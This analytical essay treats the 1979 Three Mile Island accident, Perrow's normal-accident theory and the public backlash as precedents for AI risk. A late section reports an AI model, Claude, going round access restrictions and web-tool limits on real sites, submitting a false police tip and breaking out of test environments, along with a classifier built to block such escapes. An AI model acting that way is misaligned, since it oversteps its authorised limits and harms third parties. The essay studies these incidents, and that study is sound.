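# Three Mile Island as a precedent for AI accidents, public backlash and self-regulation

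## The accident of March 1979 and what the Kemeny Commission found

On March 28, 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the accident for what followed: a theory of why complex systems fail, a public turn against nuclear power, and a safety inspectorate that the industry set up for itself. Each has a possible counterpart in AI, but the strength of the comparison depends partly on what happened at the plant.

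The plant stands on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles from Harrisburg, the state capital. A local utility, Metropolitan Edison, ran its two reactors. Unit 2, where the accident happened, was a Babcock & Wilcox design and had been in commercial service for only three months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, was only four years old. Congress had created it from part of the Atomic Energy Commission so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate the industry. J. Samuel Walker, in *Three Mile Island* (2004), considers the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

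### How the reactor stays cool

Unit 2 was a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type. In this design, uranium fuel in thin metal tubes heats water in a sealed loop called the primary system, where high pressure keeps the water liquid at around 600 degrees Fahrenheit. Pumps push this water through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. A steady flow of feedwater keeps removing heat from the reactor.

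The pressurizer, a tank of water and steam, keeps the pressure in the primary system steady. The relief valve on top of it opens to release excess pressure.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it is switched off. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments left in the fuel go on decaying. Just after shutdown they give off about 6 percent of the reactor's full power, which is well over 100 megawatts in a reactor of this size. This heat fades over hours and days, and until it does, the fuel will melt unless there is water around it.

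### The morning of March 28

The detailed chronology comes mainly from the commission that President Carter appointed in April 1979 under John Kemeny, and from an inquiry that Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, led for the NRC.

The main feedwater pumps stopped about 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. Workers' attempts to clear a blockage in the water purification system probably triggered the failure, though the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* leaves open whether the fault was mechanical or electrical. The turbine shut down automatically. With less heat leaving the primary system, its pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds into the accident, the reactor also shut down automatically. These responses were normal. A few seconds later, the pressure had dropped far enough that the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

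The operators mistakenly believed that the valve had shut because a light on their panel had gone out. The light only showed whether the valve was receiving the electrical command to open, so it went out when the command ended, even if the valve was still open. The utility had installed the light after the valve failed in an incident about a year earlier.

Backup feedwater pumps had started within seconds, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. A crew had tested that system two days earlier and most likely forgot to reopen the valves. Lights on the panel showed that both were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody noticed the other for eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission concluded that this lapse made little difference to the damage, although it added to the confusion.

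About two minutes in, low pressure set off the emergency cooling pumps, which began forcing around 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary system. About two and a half minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and cut the other back to a small fraction of its flow, and this decision caused the damage. They reduced the flow because the pressurizer's water gauge read high and was climbing. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure.

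The reactor vessel had no water gauge. The designers had seen no need for one because the vessel was always full in normal operation, so the operators judged its water level by the level in the pressurizer. This method fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. Water surges up toward the opening while steam collects in the reactor below, so the gauge reads full even as the core loses water. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms were sounding, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones.

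As the pressure fell, the cooling water began to boil, and the main pumps, now moving a mixture of steam and water, shook violently. The operators stopped two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core. By then, 100 minutes into the accident, about 32,000 gallons had escaped, more than a third of the water in the system. The upper part of the fuel was soon out of the water. The metal tubes holding the fuel burst and reacted with the steam, which produced hydrogen.

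A newly arrived shift supervisor suspected the relief valve, and at 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a second valve on the same line, stopping the leak after two hours and 22 minutes. Nobody in the room yet understood that the core was uncovered, and the crew did not turn the emergency cooling back up for most of another hour. The station manager declared a general emergency at 7:24. The crew did not get a main pump running steadily again until about 7:50 that evening.

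The accident was worse than the investigators of 1979 and 1980 knew. Rogovin's team concluded in January 1980 that the plant had come within 30 to 60 minutes of a meltdown, but much of the core had already melted. A camera lowered into the vessel in 1982 showed a bed of rubble under an empty space where the top of the core had been. Later inspections found that about half of the core had melted and some 20 tons had flowed to the bottom of the vessel, but the vessel held. According to the NRC's chronology, crews began removing the fuel in October 1985 and finished in January 1990.

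### Radiation and health

Very little of the radioactivity escaped. Most of what did was xenon and krypton, gases that disperse and do not build up in the body. About 15 curies of radioactive iodine, which is more dangerous, also escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above the natural background, which is 100 to 125 millirem a year there. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem. The highest possible dose, to a person standing at the edge of the site, was under 100 millirem.

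The Kemeny Commission used similar figures to calculate that the accident could be expected to cause less than one additional fatal cancer, in a population where about 325,000 people would die of cancer anyway. No study could detect an effect of that size. The commission concluded that the accident's main effect on health was mental stress.

NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* also reports no injuries or deaths and cites more than a dozen epidemiological studies. NEI is the nuclear industry's trade association, so it is not neutral, but independent groups mostly agree with it. Columbia University researchers compared cancer rates near the plant with estimates of where the wind had carried the release, and in 1990 they reported no convincing link to radiation. Through 1998, a University of Pittsburgh team followed about 32,000 people who had lived within five miles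 of the plant, and it found no consistent evidence of extra deaths from the release.

The main dissenter was Steve Wing, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina. In 1997 he and his colleagues reanalyzed the Columbia data and found that lung cancer and leukemia had risen more where the plume had probably passed. They argued that the earlier team had ruled out a radiation effect in advance by accepting the official doses. The Columbia researchers rejected this reading. Wing had worked with lawyers for about 2,000 residents suing the plant's owners. A federal judge had dismissed the residents' claims in 1996 for lack of evidence that they had received high doses.

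The dispute is mainly about the size of the doses. If the official estimates are even roughly right, radiation cannot explain increases as large as those Wing found. In Wing's favor, some of the plant's monitors went off scale in the first hours, so that part of the record had to be reconstructed. But government agencies collected thousands of samples of air, water, milk, soil and food, and the NRC reports that they contained only very low levels of radioactive material from the accident. A release many times larger should have shown up in those samples. The official account is more likely to be right, though nobody can rule out a small number of cancers.

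### What officials told the public

The public had none of these figures at the time and heard a series of contradictory statements instead. At a press conference late on Wednesday morning, the day of the accident, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, passed on the utility's assurance that everything was under control. Before it ended, his staff had received word of radiation off the site. That afternoon he told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. On Thursday an NRC inspector announced that the danger to people outside the plant was over.

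On Friday, the worst day, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a stack at the plant during a planned release of gas. NRC staff at headquarters in Maryland had just calculated, based on a mistaken understanding of what the plant was venting, that people on the ground might be receiving radiation at the same rate. They took the matching numbers as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh telephoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who backed away from the advice. Thornburgh first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors, then shortly after noon advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave and closed the schools in that zone.

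Over the weekend NRC specialists worried that a hydrogen bubble at the top of the reactor vessel might explode. They disagreed, and the story reached the press on Saturday night. An explosion would have needed free oxygen, but the vessel contained almost none, because in those conditions surplus hydrogen recombines with oxygen as fast as the oxygen forms. By the time President Carter toured the plant on Sunday, April 1, the experts on site were beginning to accept this.

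Thornburgh's advice covered a few thousand people. A survey for the NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left, several times the population of the five-mile zone. These people had heard three different accounts in three days from the officials they were supposed to rely on, and leaving for a week was a sensible response to that.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

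Something very similar had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. On September 24, 1977, the reactor lost feedwater, its relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They were luckier than the crew at Three Mile Island: their reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the fuel was not damaged.

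Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognized the danger. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly proposed that the company warn its customers against cutting emergency cooling based on the pressurizer gauge. Bert Dunn, who was responsible for analyzing emergency cooling, wrote a blunter memo in February 1978, warning that the same mistake at full power could well uncover the core and damage the fuel. The proposal then stalled between two departments. One feared that leaving the pumps on might cause other problems, and its question to the other went unanswered for months. Metropolitan Edison's operators received no new instructions before the March 1979 accident.

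There were other warnings. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out that the pressurizer gauge could mislead operators during a small leak, and Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed the agency about Davis-Besse for more than a year and met with two of its commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

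Several people had foreseen the crucial part of the sequence at Three Mile Island, and one had put it in a memo. But they had no channel for warning the control room, and no office at the NRC or in the industry had the job of studying incidents at one plant and alerting the rest.

### The Kemeny Commission

Carter announced the commission on April 11, 1979 and gave it about six months to report. Kemeny was a mathematician, the president of Dartmouth College and a co-inventor of the programming language BASIC. The other eleven members included Governor Bruce Babbitt of Arizona, a founder of Texas Instruments, the president of the steelworkers' union, a sociologist, a journalist, the head of the National Audubon Society, and a mother from Middletown. Only one, Thomas Pigford of Berkeley, was a professor of nuclear engineering. Congress gave the commission the power to issue subpoenas and take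 testimony under oath, and its staff took more than 150 depositions. The commission delivered its report on October 30.

The commission's central judgment was that the fundamental problems were "people-related". The equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But the commission did not blame the operators alone. Their training had prepared them for routine running and for single, simple failures. Their emergency procedures were confusing, and the control room's design made the information they most needed hard to see. A candidate could do badly on parts of the NRC's licensing exam, including emergency procedures, and still pass on the average. The utility also lacked the expertise to run the plant properly. Charles Perrow, the sociologist behind the theory of normal accidents, later argued that even this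 account put too much weight on human error. Rogovin's inquiry reached much the same conclusions as the commission and found the main weakness in management.

The commission criticized the NRC most harshly. The agency's staff had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and neglected small leaks, which are far more common. They tended to assume that a plant was safe if it complied with the regulations, and they had no systematic way of learning from incidents such as Davis-Besse. The commission attributed these failures to a "mindset", a settled belief that years of operation without a public casualty had shown nuclear plants to be safe enough. It concluded that the NRC, as then organized, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

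Based on these findings, the commission made 44 recommendations. It wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator answerable to the president. It also asked for accredited training schools, better control rooms, new plants far from cities, and approved emergency plans before any new reactor could start up. It called on the industry to set and police its own standards, which the utilities had already begun to do by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power. Much of the rest happened in some form, and the NRC now keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

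The commission could not agree on whether to stop building reactors in the meantime. Kemeny (1979) described the vote in *Supplemental Views*, the personal statements published with the report. Six members voted to issue no new construction permits until the president and Congress had had time to consider the findings, four voted against, and two abstained, leaving the proposal one vote short of the seven it needed. Eight of the twelve supported some version of a halt, but they could not agree on the criteria. Peterson, the Audubon Society's president, wrote in *Supplemental Views* that a second proposal also narrowly failed. Six of the nine members voting wanted to refuse permits to plants that did not follow the new advice on remote sites. Peterson blamed a minority that resisted anything likely to slow construction, and accused the commission of sharing the mindset it had criticized.

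The consumer advocate Ralph Nader also criticized the commission. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he accused it of deliberately avoiding clear answers and noted the industry's relief. Congress took up the question the day after the report came out, at a joint hearing published as U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980). Representative Morris Udall, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, had opposed a moratorium before the accident and now leaned toward a conditional one. But the House rejected a six-month halt by 254 votes to 135, according to LCV's *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979), a League of Conservation Voters scorecard. LCV acknowledged that the vote was partly symbolic because the NRC had already stopped issuing construction permits on its own.

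Senator Gary Hart, who chaired the hearing, thought the commission had left out the question on every American's mind, which was whether nuclear plants had become too large and complex to run and regulate safely. Peterson had already answered that the plants' complexity, together with ordinary human failings, would lead to a much more serious accident "somewhere, sometime".

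## Perrow's theory of normal accidents and its use for AI

Charles Perrow, then a sociologist at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, came to a conclusion close to Peterson's while working on a paper the Kemeny Commission had requested about the organizational side of the accident. He was new to the subject of industrial accidents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Most people at the time blamed accidents on a broken machine or a careless operator, but as Perrow read the reports from the plant, he came to think that neither explained this one. He published his view in 1981 in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* and extended it to other hazardous technologies, such as chemical plants and aircraft, in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

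The 1981 article begins with the labels companies prefer for accidents. An owner would most like to call an accident "unique", because nobody is liable for a freak event such as a giant earthquake. Failing that, the owner calls it "discrete", meaning that one part or one person failed and the company can fix the problem. Babcock & Wilcox did this two months after Three Mile Island, when it blamed a single stuck valve and operators who had not followed procedure. Perrow called it a normal accident, a category no owner wants to admit exists. In a normal accident, several small failures of equipment, design and judgment interact and do far more harm than they would separately, and the people in charge cannot understand what is happening at the time. He thought that better training and equipment would make such accidents rarer but could never rule them out.

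A normal accident can still be very rare. Perrow compared such accidents to death, which is normal for everyone even though each person dies only once. A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course repeats the comparison.

### Complexity and coupling

In 1981 Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. *Normal Accidents* treats them as two separate properties, and the theory applies only to systems that have both.

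A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of production, in ways that its designers and operators did not foresee. The clearest case at Three Mile Island was the pressurizer gauge, which was working properly but, because of the stuck valve, no longer showed how much water was in the reactor.

A tightly coupled system has "no slack or buffer or give" between one step and the next, according to Perrow's book, as quoted in the essay *when accidents are normal*. Perrow's example was the steam generators. In the Babcock & Wilcox design they could boil dry two or three minutes after losing feedwater, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two rival designs. The crew took eight minutes to notice the closed valves that were blocking the backup supply.

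Tight coupling explains less of the accident than complexity does. The Kemeny Commission found that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater mattered little, and that the leak that did the harm lasted more than two hours. The crew had time to act but did not know what was wrong. However, they had cut back the cooling within the first five minutes, before anyone could have worked out what kind of accident it was, which supports Perrow's argument about tight coupling.

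A system can have one property without the other. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, notes that many health care organizations are complex in Perrow's sense but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. Perrow put the two properties on the axes of a chart, which he reprinted in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. These are examples from its four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
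|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

A dam can fail quickly, but in ways that engineers can predict. On an assembly line, a fault stays where it is, and the manager can stop the line. Universities have many unplanned interactions, but little in them has to happen within minutes. Only the systems in the top right cell of Perrow's grid, which also include chemical plants and space missions, can fail in unexpected ways and leave too little time to work out what is happening. Perrow placed the systems by judgment because neither property has a unit of measurement.

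The theory implies that safeguards can create new risks, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the plant. The light that misled the crew about the relief valve had been a safety improvement. During the accident, a supervisor vented radioactive gas partly because he feared that a backup safety system would leak if he had to use it. A Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend a direct gauge of the water in the core, because it would create other problems. Perrow also reports that new instructions to leave the emergency pumps running, issued after the accident, proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that experts then moved them back toward the old ones.

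Perrow also thought that no organization could run such a plant well, because complex interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. When interactions are complex, operators need freedom to investigate and improvise, since central managers cannot foresee what they will face. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, since one operator's action immediately affects everyone else's work and there is no time to confer. He therefore saw little hope in management reform. In 1981 he argued that the United States could do without nuclear power, which then supplied about 12 percent of its electricity.

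### Was the accident preventable?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, challenged Perrow's theory using Three Mile Island, the accident that had inspired it. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argued that ignored warnings and poor management caused the accident, and that better managers could have prevented it.

The record strongly supports this argument. The crucial sequence was foreseeable, as the Davis-Besse incident and Bert Dunn's memo had shown. Babcock & Wilcox only had to write to the utilities that used its reactors, and it did so quickly once the accident had happened. Ordinary office miscommunication kept it from doing so earlier. Perrow recounts that an engineer who wanted an answer about the warning finally met the responsible manager at a water cooler. The manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off, leaving the engineer unsure which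 problem he meant.

Perrow's article also lists faults at the plant that stricter managers might not have tolerated. Relief valves of this kind had failed at least 11 times at other plants. The valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators could no longer rely on readings from its drain pipe to tell them it was open. The accident probably started with a faulty valve in the water purification system, which staff had tried but failed to repair.

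Perrow had answered this objection twenty years before Hopkins made it. He argued that a warning stands out only after the accident, when investigators know what to look for. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could have acted on them all. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox insisted that the memo had been a low priority, behind work required by new NRC safety standards, and Perrow thought he was right. Some of the company's experts also feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer and damage the plant. Even operators who had read the memo would have had to recognize which kind of leak they were facing, and a member of the Kemeny Commission pointed out that they had to decide about the pumps before they could know.

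This answer is good for the 2,000 reports but weak for Dunn's memo. The memo would have been most useful to a crew that did not understand its leak, since it described the error to avoid while they worked out what was happening. Hopkins has the better case on whether the accident was preventable, but Perrow better explains why trained people stood in front of the panel for two hours without seeing what was wrong.

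### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues answered Perrow by studying hazardous organizations that seldom have accidents. They looked at nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes their findings. These organizations treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough for faults. They bring in people with different training so that an odd event gets more than one interpretation, and they always have a small group watching the state of the whole system. They practice improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and stop work.

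If this is right, an organization can escape Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that such organizations let the people on the spot make decisions but set goals and culture centrally, so people acting independently still work toward the same goals.

Perrow replied that good organizations have normal accidents too. In 2012 he still defined them as accidents that happen even though everyone is trying very hard to be safe. No safety record can then count against the theory, because thirty years without an accident may just mean that it has not happened yet. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, point out that an inevitable accident hardly matters if the expected wait is longer than the life of the system. They think both theories are right at different times. A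 careful organization's daily practice slowly drifts from its written procedures, and then an emergency requires a kind of coordination that the organization no longer has. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), the systems engineer Nancy Leveson analyzes the same features of accidents as Perrow but is more confident that engineers can manage them.

One way to test the two accounts would be to give experienced engineers the event reports from 1977 and 1978, without telling them what happened later, and ask them to rank the reports by urgency. If they ranked the Davis-Besse report near the top, that would support Hopkins's view that the warning was visible at the time, whereas if they found hundreds of other reports just as alarming, that would support Perrow.

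Perrow's theory implies that better management of the same machines can lower the accident rate only so far. American utilities have kept running the same basic types of reactor, and none of these reactors has melted its fuel since 1979. This favors Hopkins, although the plants' equipment improved as well as their management. Reactors did melt down at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but investigators found neglected warnings there too.

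### Early applications to AI

Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI policy in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), arguing that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque and interact at high speed. Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a checklist. An engineer scores an AI system's coupling and complexity from 1 to 5 and estimates how long its outputs take to have an effect. They admit that the scores are partly subjective, because a process that baffles a novice may be simple to an expert. They also cite the conflicting gauges at Three Mile Island to warn that a tool that explains an AI's behavior incorrectly can do more harm than having no tool.

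*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, cites the maintenance tag that hid a warning light at Three Mile Island as an example of a small interaction with large effects. The example is poor because the closed valves that the light indicated hardly affected the damage. The pressurizer gauge would have been a better one.

Dietterich drew on the high-reliability research instead, and argued that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot work reliably. He cited police in South Wales, whose face recognition system produced 2,451 false alarms at 15 events while finding 234 wanted people. A team that checks every alarm might cope with that, but an officer with a body camera in an armed confrontation could not. He also wanted AI systems to monitor their human teams for overconfidence and to have the power to halt operations,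 though by Perrow's reasoning this adds another safeguard that can fail in unexpected ways.

### Workarounds that become routine

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) offered another reading of the accident. Its title comes from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, so NASA gradually came to regard the erosion as acceptable. Vaughan argued that competent people had followed the rules while their idea of what was normal shifted, and that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

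Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from this research. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution. People start to treat past success as evidence of safety. The division of labor keeps information from the people who need it, even though no one is hiding anything, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy." Finally, regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

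Barkett and colleagues use Three Mile Island mainly to illustrate structural secrecy. In their account, the operators had handled years of minor anomalies with informal workarounds, which became standard practice. By March 1979 the plant's daily routine differed so much from its written procedures that the crew could not recognize a real emergency. They present this explanation as a complement to Perrow's theory.

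The "years" do not easily fit a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. Perrow's article does support a milder version. Operators were bypassing a tank with a burst safety disc, expected to find an occasional valve in the wrong position, and had lived with the leaking relief valve for weeks. But workarounds do not explain the error that destroyed the core. The operators followed their training when they cut the emergency cooling. The idea fits the industry and the NRC better, since it closely resembles the "mindset" that the Kemeny Commission found there.

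Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in AI development:

- Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a delay.
- Good benchmark scores and uneventful releases lower the bar for the next model. The paper points to OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents escaped a test environment, as a sign that such confidence is misplaced.
- Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on a release, and several researchers have resigned in public over this.
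- AI companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

They consider the loss of independent oversight the most advanced of the four. But "erosion" is an odd word for it, because AI never had much independent oversight to lose, and they call AI governance embryonic.

Their main remedy is to give safety staff the power to stop a release, and to have those staff report to someone other than the managers who want to ship it. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and to require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release.

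The paper studies three disasters chosen because they were well documented, so it can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. It also acknowledges that revised safety policies and departing researchers are as consistent with companies that are learning as with companies whose standards are slipping. To tell the two apart, it proposes examining the published revisions of those policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings, and if standards are slipping, they should follow competitors' moves. This test is worth doing, since the documents are public, but timing alone may not settle the question because a rival's new model often brings new safety findings with it. Whether each revision loosens or tightens the rules would be better evidence.

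### An AI example: Claude on real websites

A recent case from the AI company Anthropic shows how the readings differ in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its model, Claude, took on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Claude submitted a form it should not have, got around access restrictions and limits on its own web tool, and exploited a software flaw. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

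On July 18, 2026, a Claude model was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip there. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

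The event looks a lot like a normal accident. Choosing pages at random, letting a model invent tasks and giving it live web access are each unremarkable in a test, but together they produced a false report to the police. Tight coupling is harder to find. Nothing checked the form before the model submitted it, but there was plenty of slack afterwards, and a spam filter was enough to contain the harm. The event therefore belongs closer to universities on Perrow's chart, which are complex but loosely coupled, than to nuclear reactors.

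The late detection fits the neglected-warnings reading better. On July 30 Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, so by then it had good reason to check its other tests with live web access. It did, and the search illustrates Perrow's point about noise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth break-in because it had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

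But Perrow's excuse is weaker for AI companies than it was for the NRC in 1979. The NRC could not properly study 2,000 reports a year, while an AI company can have a model read millions of transcripts. The company still has to know what to look for, and a search for break-ins could easily miss a false form on a public website.

Which reading is right depends on what Anthropic's staff had seen before July 18. If they had often watched Claude work around restrictions in tests and come to regard this as a harmless quirk, that would be normalization of deviance. If someone had warned that a test on live websites could submit real forms, the case would resemble Davis-Besse. If neither happened, Perrow's account fits best.

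Perrow's argument about safeguards also supports one of Anthropic's responses and raises a concern about another. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, which removes a dangerous connection and adds nothing that could fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company had built after the earlier break-ins and that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier may well be worth having, but it is a new part that can fail in its own ways.

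The comparison with the reactor at Three Mile Island breaks down because a reactor does not pursue goals. Safety engineers often picture safeguards as layers with holes in them, where an accident happens when the holes line up by chance. A model trying to finish a task may look for a way past whatever blocks it, so an accident no longer depends on chance alone. Anthropic found that models had exploited several faults in the setup of its test environments, though none of these led to a break-in outside those environments. Anyone who estimates the safety of an AI system by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards, as if they were independent, will therefore overestimate its safety.

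Unlike cooling water, however, Claude can be retrained, and Anthropic says it is changing the training to make such behavior less likely. The closer parallel at Three Mile Island may be the crew, who also acted on their own reading of the situation. They wanted to protect the reactor but misunderstood its condition, so clearer instruments would have helped them. Making a restriction clearer will not stop a model that already recognizes it and works around it anyway.

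## Public backlash, the decline of reactor building and the forecast for AI

Three Mile Island is also the standard example of a public backlash against a technology. The usual account is that the accident turned Americans against nuclear power and utilities stopped building reactors, so one bad accident could do the same to AI. Polls partly support this account, but the construction record supports it less, because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident.

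### Opinion before and after

In October 1978, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by about two to one in the Harris poll. Their lead fell from 26 percentage points to 1 just after the accident, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which draws on more than forty polls. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared in the autumn around the time the Kemeny Commission released its report, and stood at 12 points in January 1980.

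The accident did little to change public views of nuclear safety. In a Harris poll the following week, 67 percent of respondents said nuclear plants were very safe or somewhat safe, slightly more than in October 1978, although fewer chose "very safe." But consistent majorities thought the utility, Metropolitan Edison, had concealed the danger. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes a poll in which 23 percent wanted to close every nuclear plant and 60 percent did not.

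The larger shift in public opinion came later. Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who compiled three decades of polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, writes in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that most Americans supported nuclear power before 1979, were ambivalent after Three Mile Island, and became firmly opposed only after Chernobyl in 1986. Langer Research (2011) reports that support for new plants fell from 61 percent in the mid-1970s to 19 percent in May 1986, during the Chernobyl crisis.

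Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* explains the years in between differently. The Iranian revolution had set off an energy crisis in 1979, and according to the paper, support for new plants fell only three years later, when people no longer saw a need for them. This explanation leaves out the sharp dip in the Harris poll, but it may explain why the dip did not last.

Opposition was also growing before the accident. In October 1978, a Harris poll found for the first time that most Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, by 56 to 35 percent. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident and found almost no change.

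### The China Syndrome

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller starring Jane Fonda and Jack Lemmon, came out twelve days before the accident. It is about a near-meltdown at a nuclear plant and the owner's attempt to cover it up. In the film, the operators think the reactor holds too much water because a gauge is stuck, which is close to what happened at Three Mile Island.

*Newsweek* ran images from the film with its coverage of the accident, and *Time* compared the utility's public statements to the script. Fonda was already an antinuclear activist. She later said of the movement, "We became a caterpillar after Three Mile Island," meaning that it had gained momentum (quoted in Reason's *Nuclear Power*, 2024).

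Television did at least as much to spread alarm. The accident took up about 40 percent of the evening news in the first week, and Walter Cronkite of CBS told viewers that the world had "never known a day quite like today." In a *New York Times* poll, 36 percent of respondents thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud, which is impossible in a reactor of this kind.

Nobody can cleanly separate the film's effect from the accident's, since they came less than two weeks apart. But both fell between the two polls on local plants, and the answers hardly changed. The film probably influenced how reporters covered the accident more than whether people would accept a plant near their homes.

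### What happened to the reactors

The construction record is the main problem for the usual view that Three Mile Island caused the decline of US reactor building. Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The Driver of US Nuclear Power's Decline?*, found that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), who present the evidence at greater length in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, report that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

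The table combines their dates with figures from *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) and the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Construction permits peak at 23 |
| 1978 | Utilities place their last order for decades |
| 1979 | About 70 reactors are operating and 94 are under construction |
| 1980–1984 | Utilities cancel 32 reactors during construction |
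| 1990 | The number of operable reactors peaks at 112 |
| 2012 | The NRC issues its next licenses to build, for the Vogtle plant in Georgia |

Utilities finished 52 of the 94 reactors and abandoned the other 42, so the number in operation rose by more than half in the eleven years after Three Mile Island. The US still had 94 operating reactors in March 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear explained*. The newest, Vogtle Unit 4, entered service in April 2024.

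Poberejsky and Gex think Hultman and Koomey make too much of the early cancellations. Most cancellations came after the accident, and before it utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction. This is a fair point, because canceling a reactor before construction starts costs a utility fairly little, while abandoning a half-built one means something has gone badly wrong. But the accident was only one of several problems at the time.

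Slower growth in electricity demand was probably the biggest cause of the decline in reactor building. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year through the 1960s, and utilities ordered plants as if this would continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3 percent. Utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need to meet the year's peak demand. From 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more, and there was no obvious demand for the power from many of the reactors they were building.

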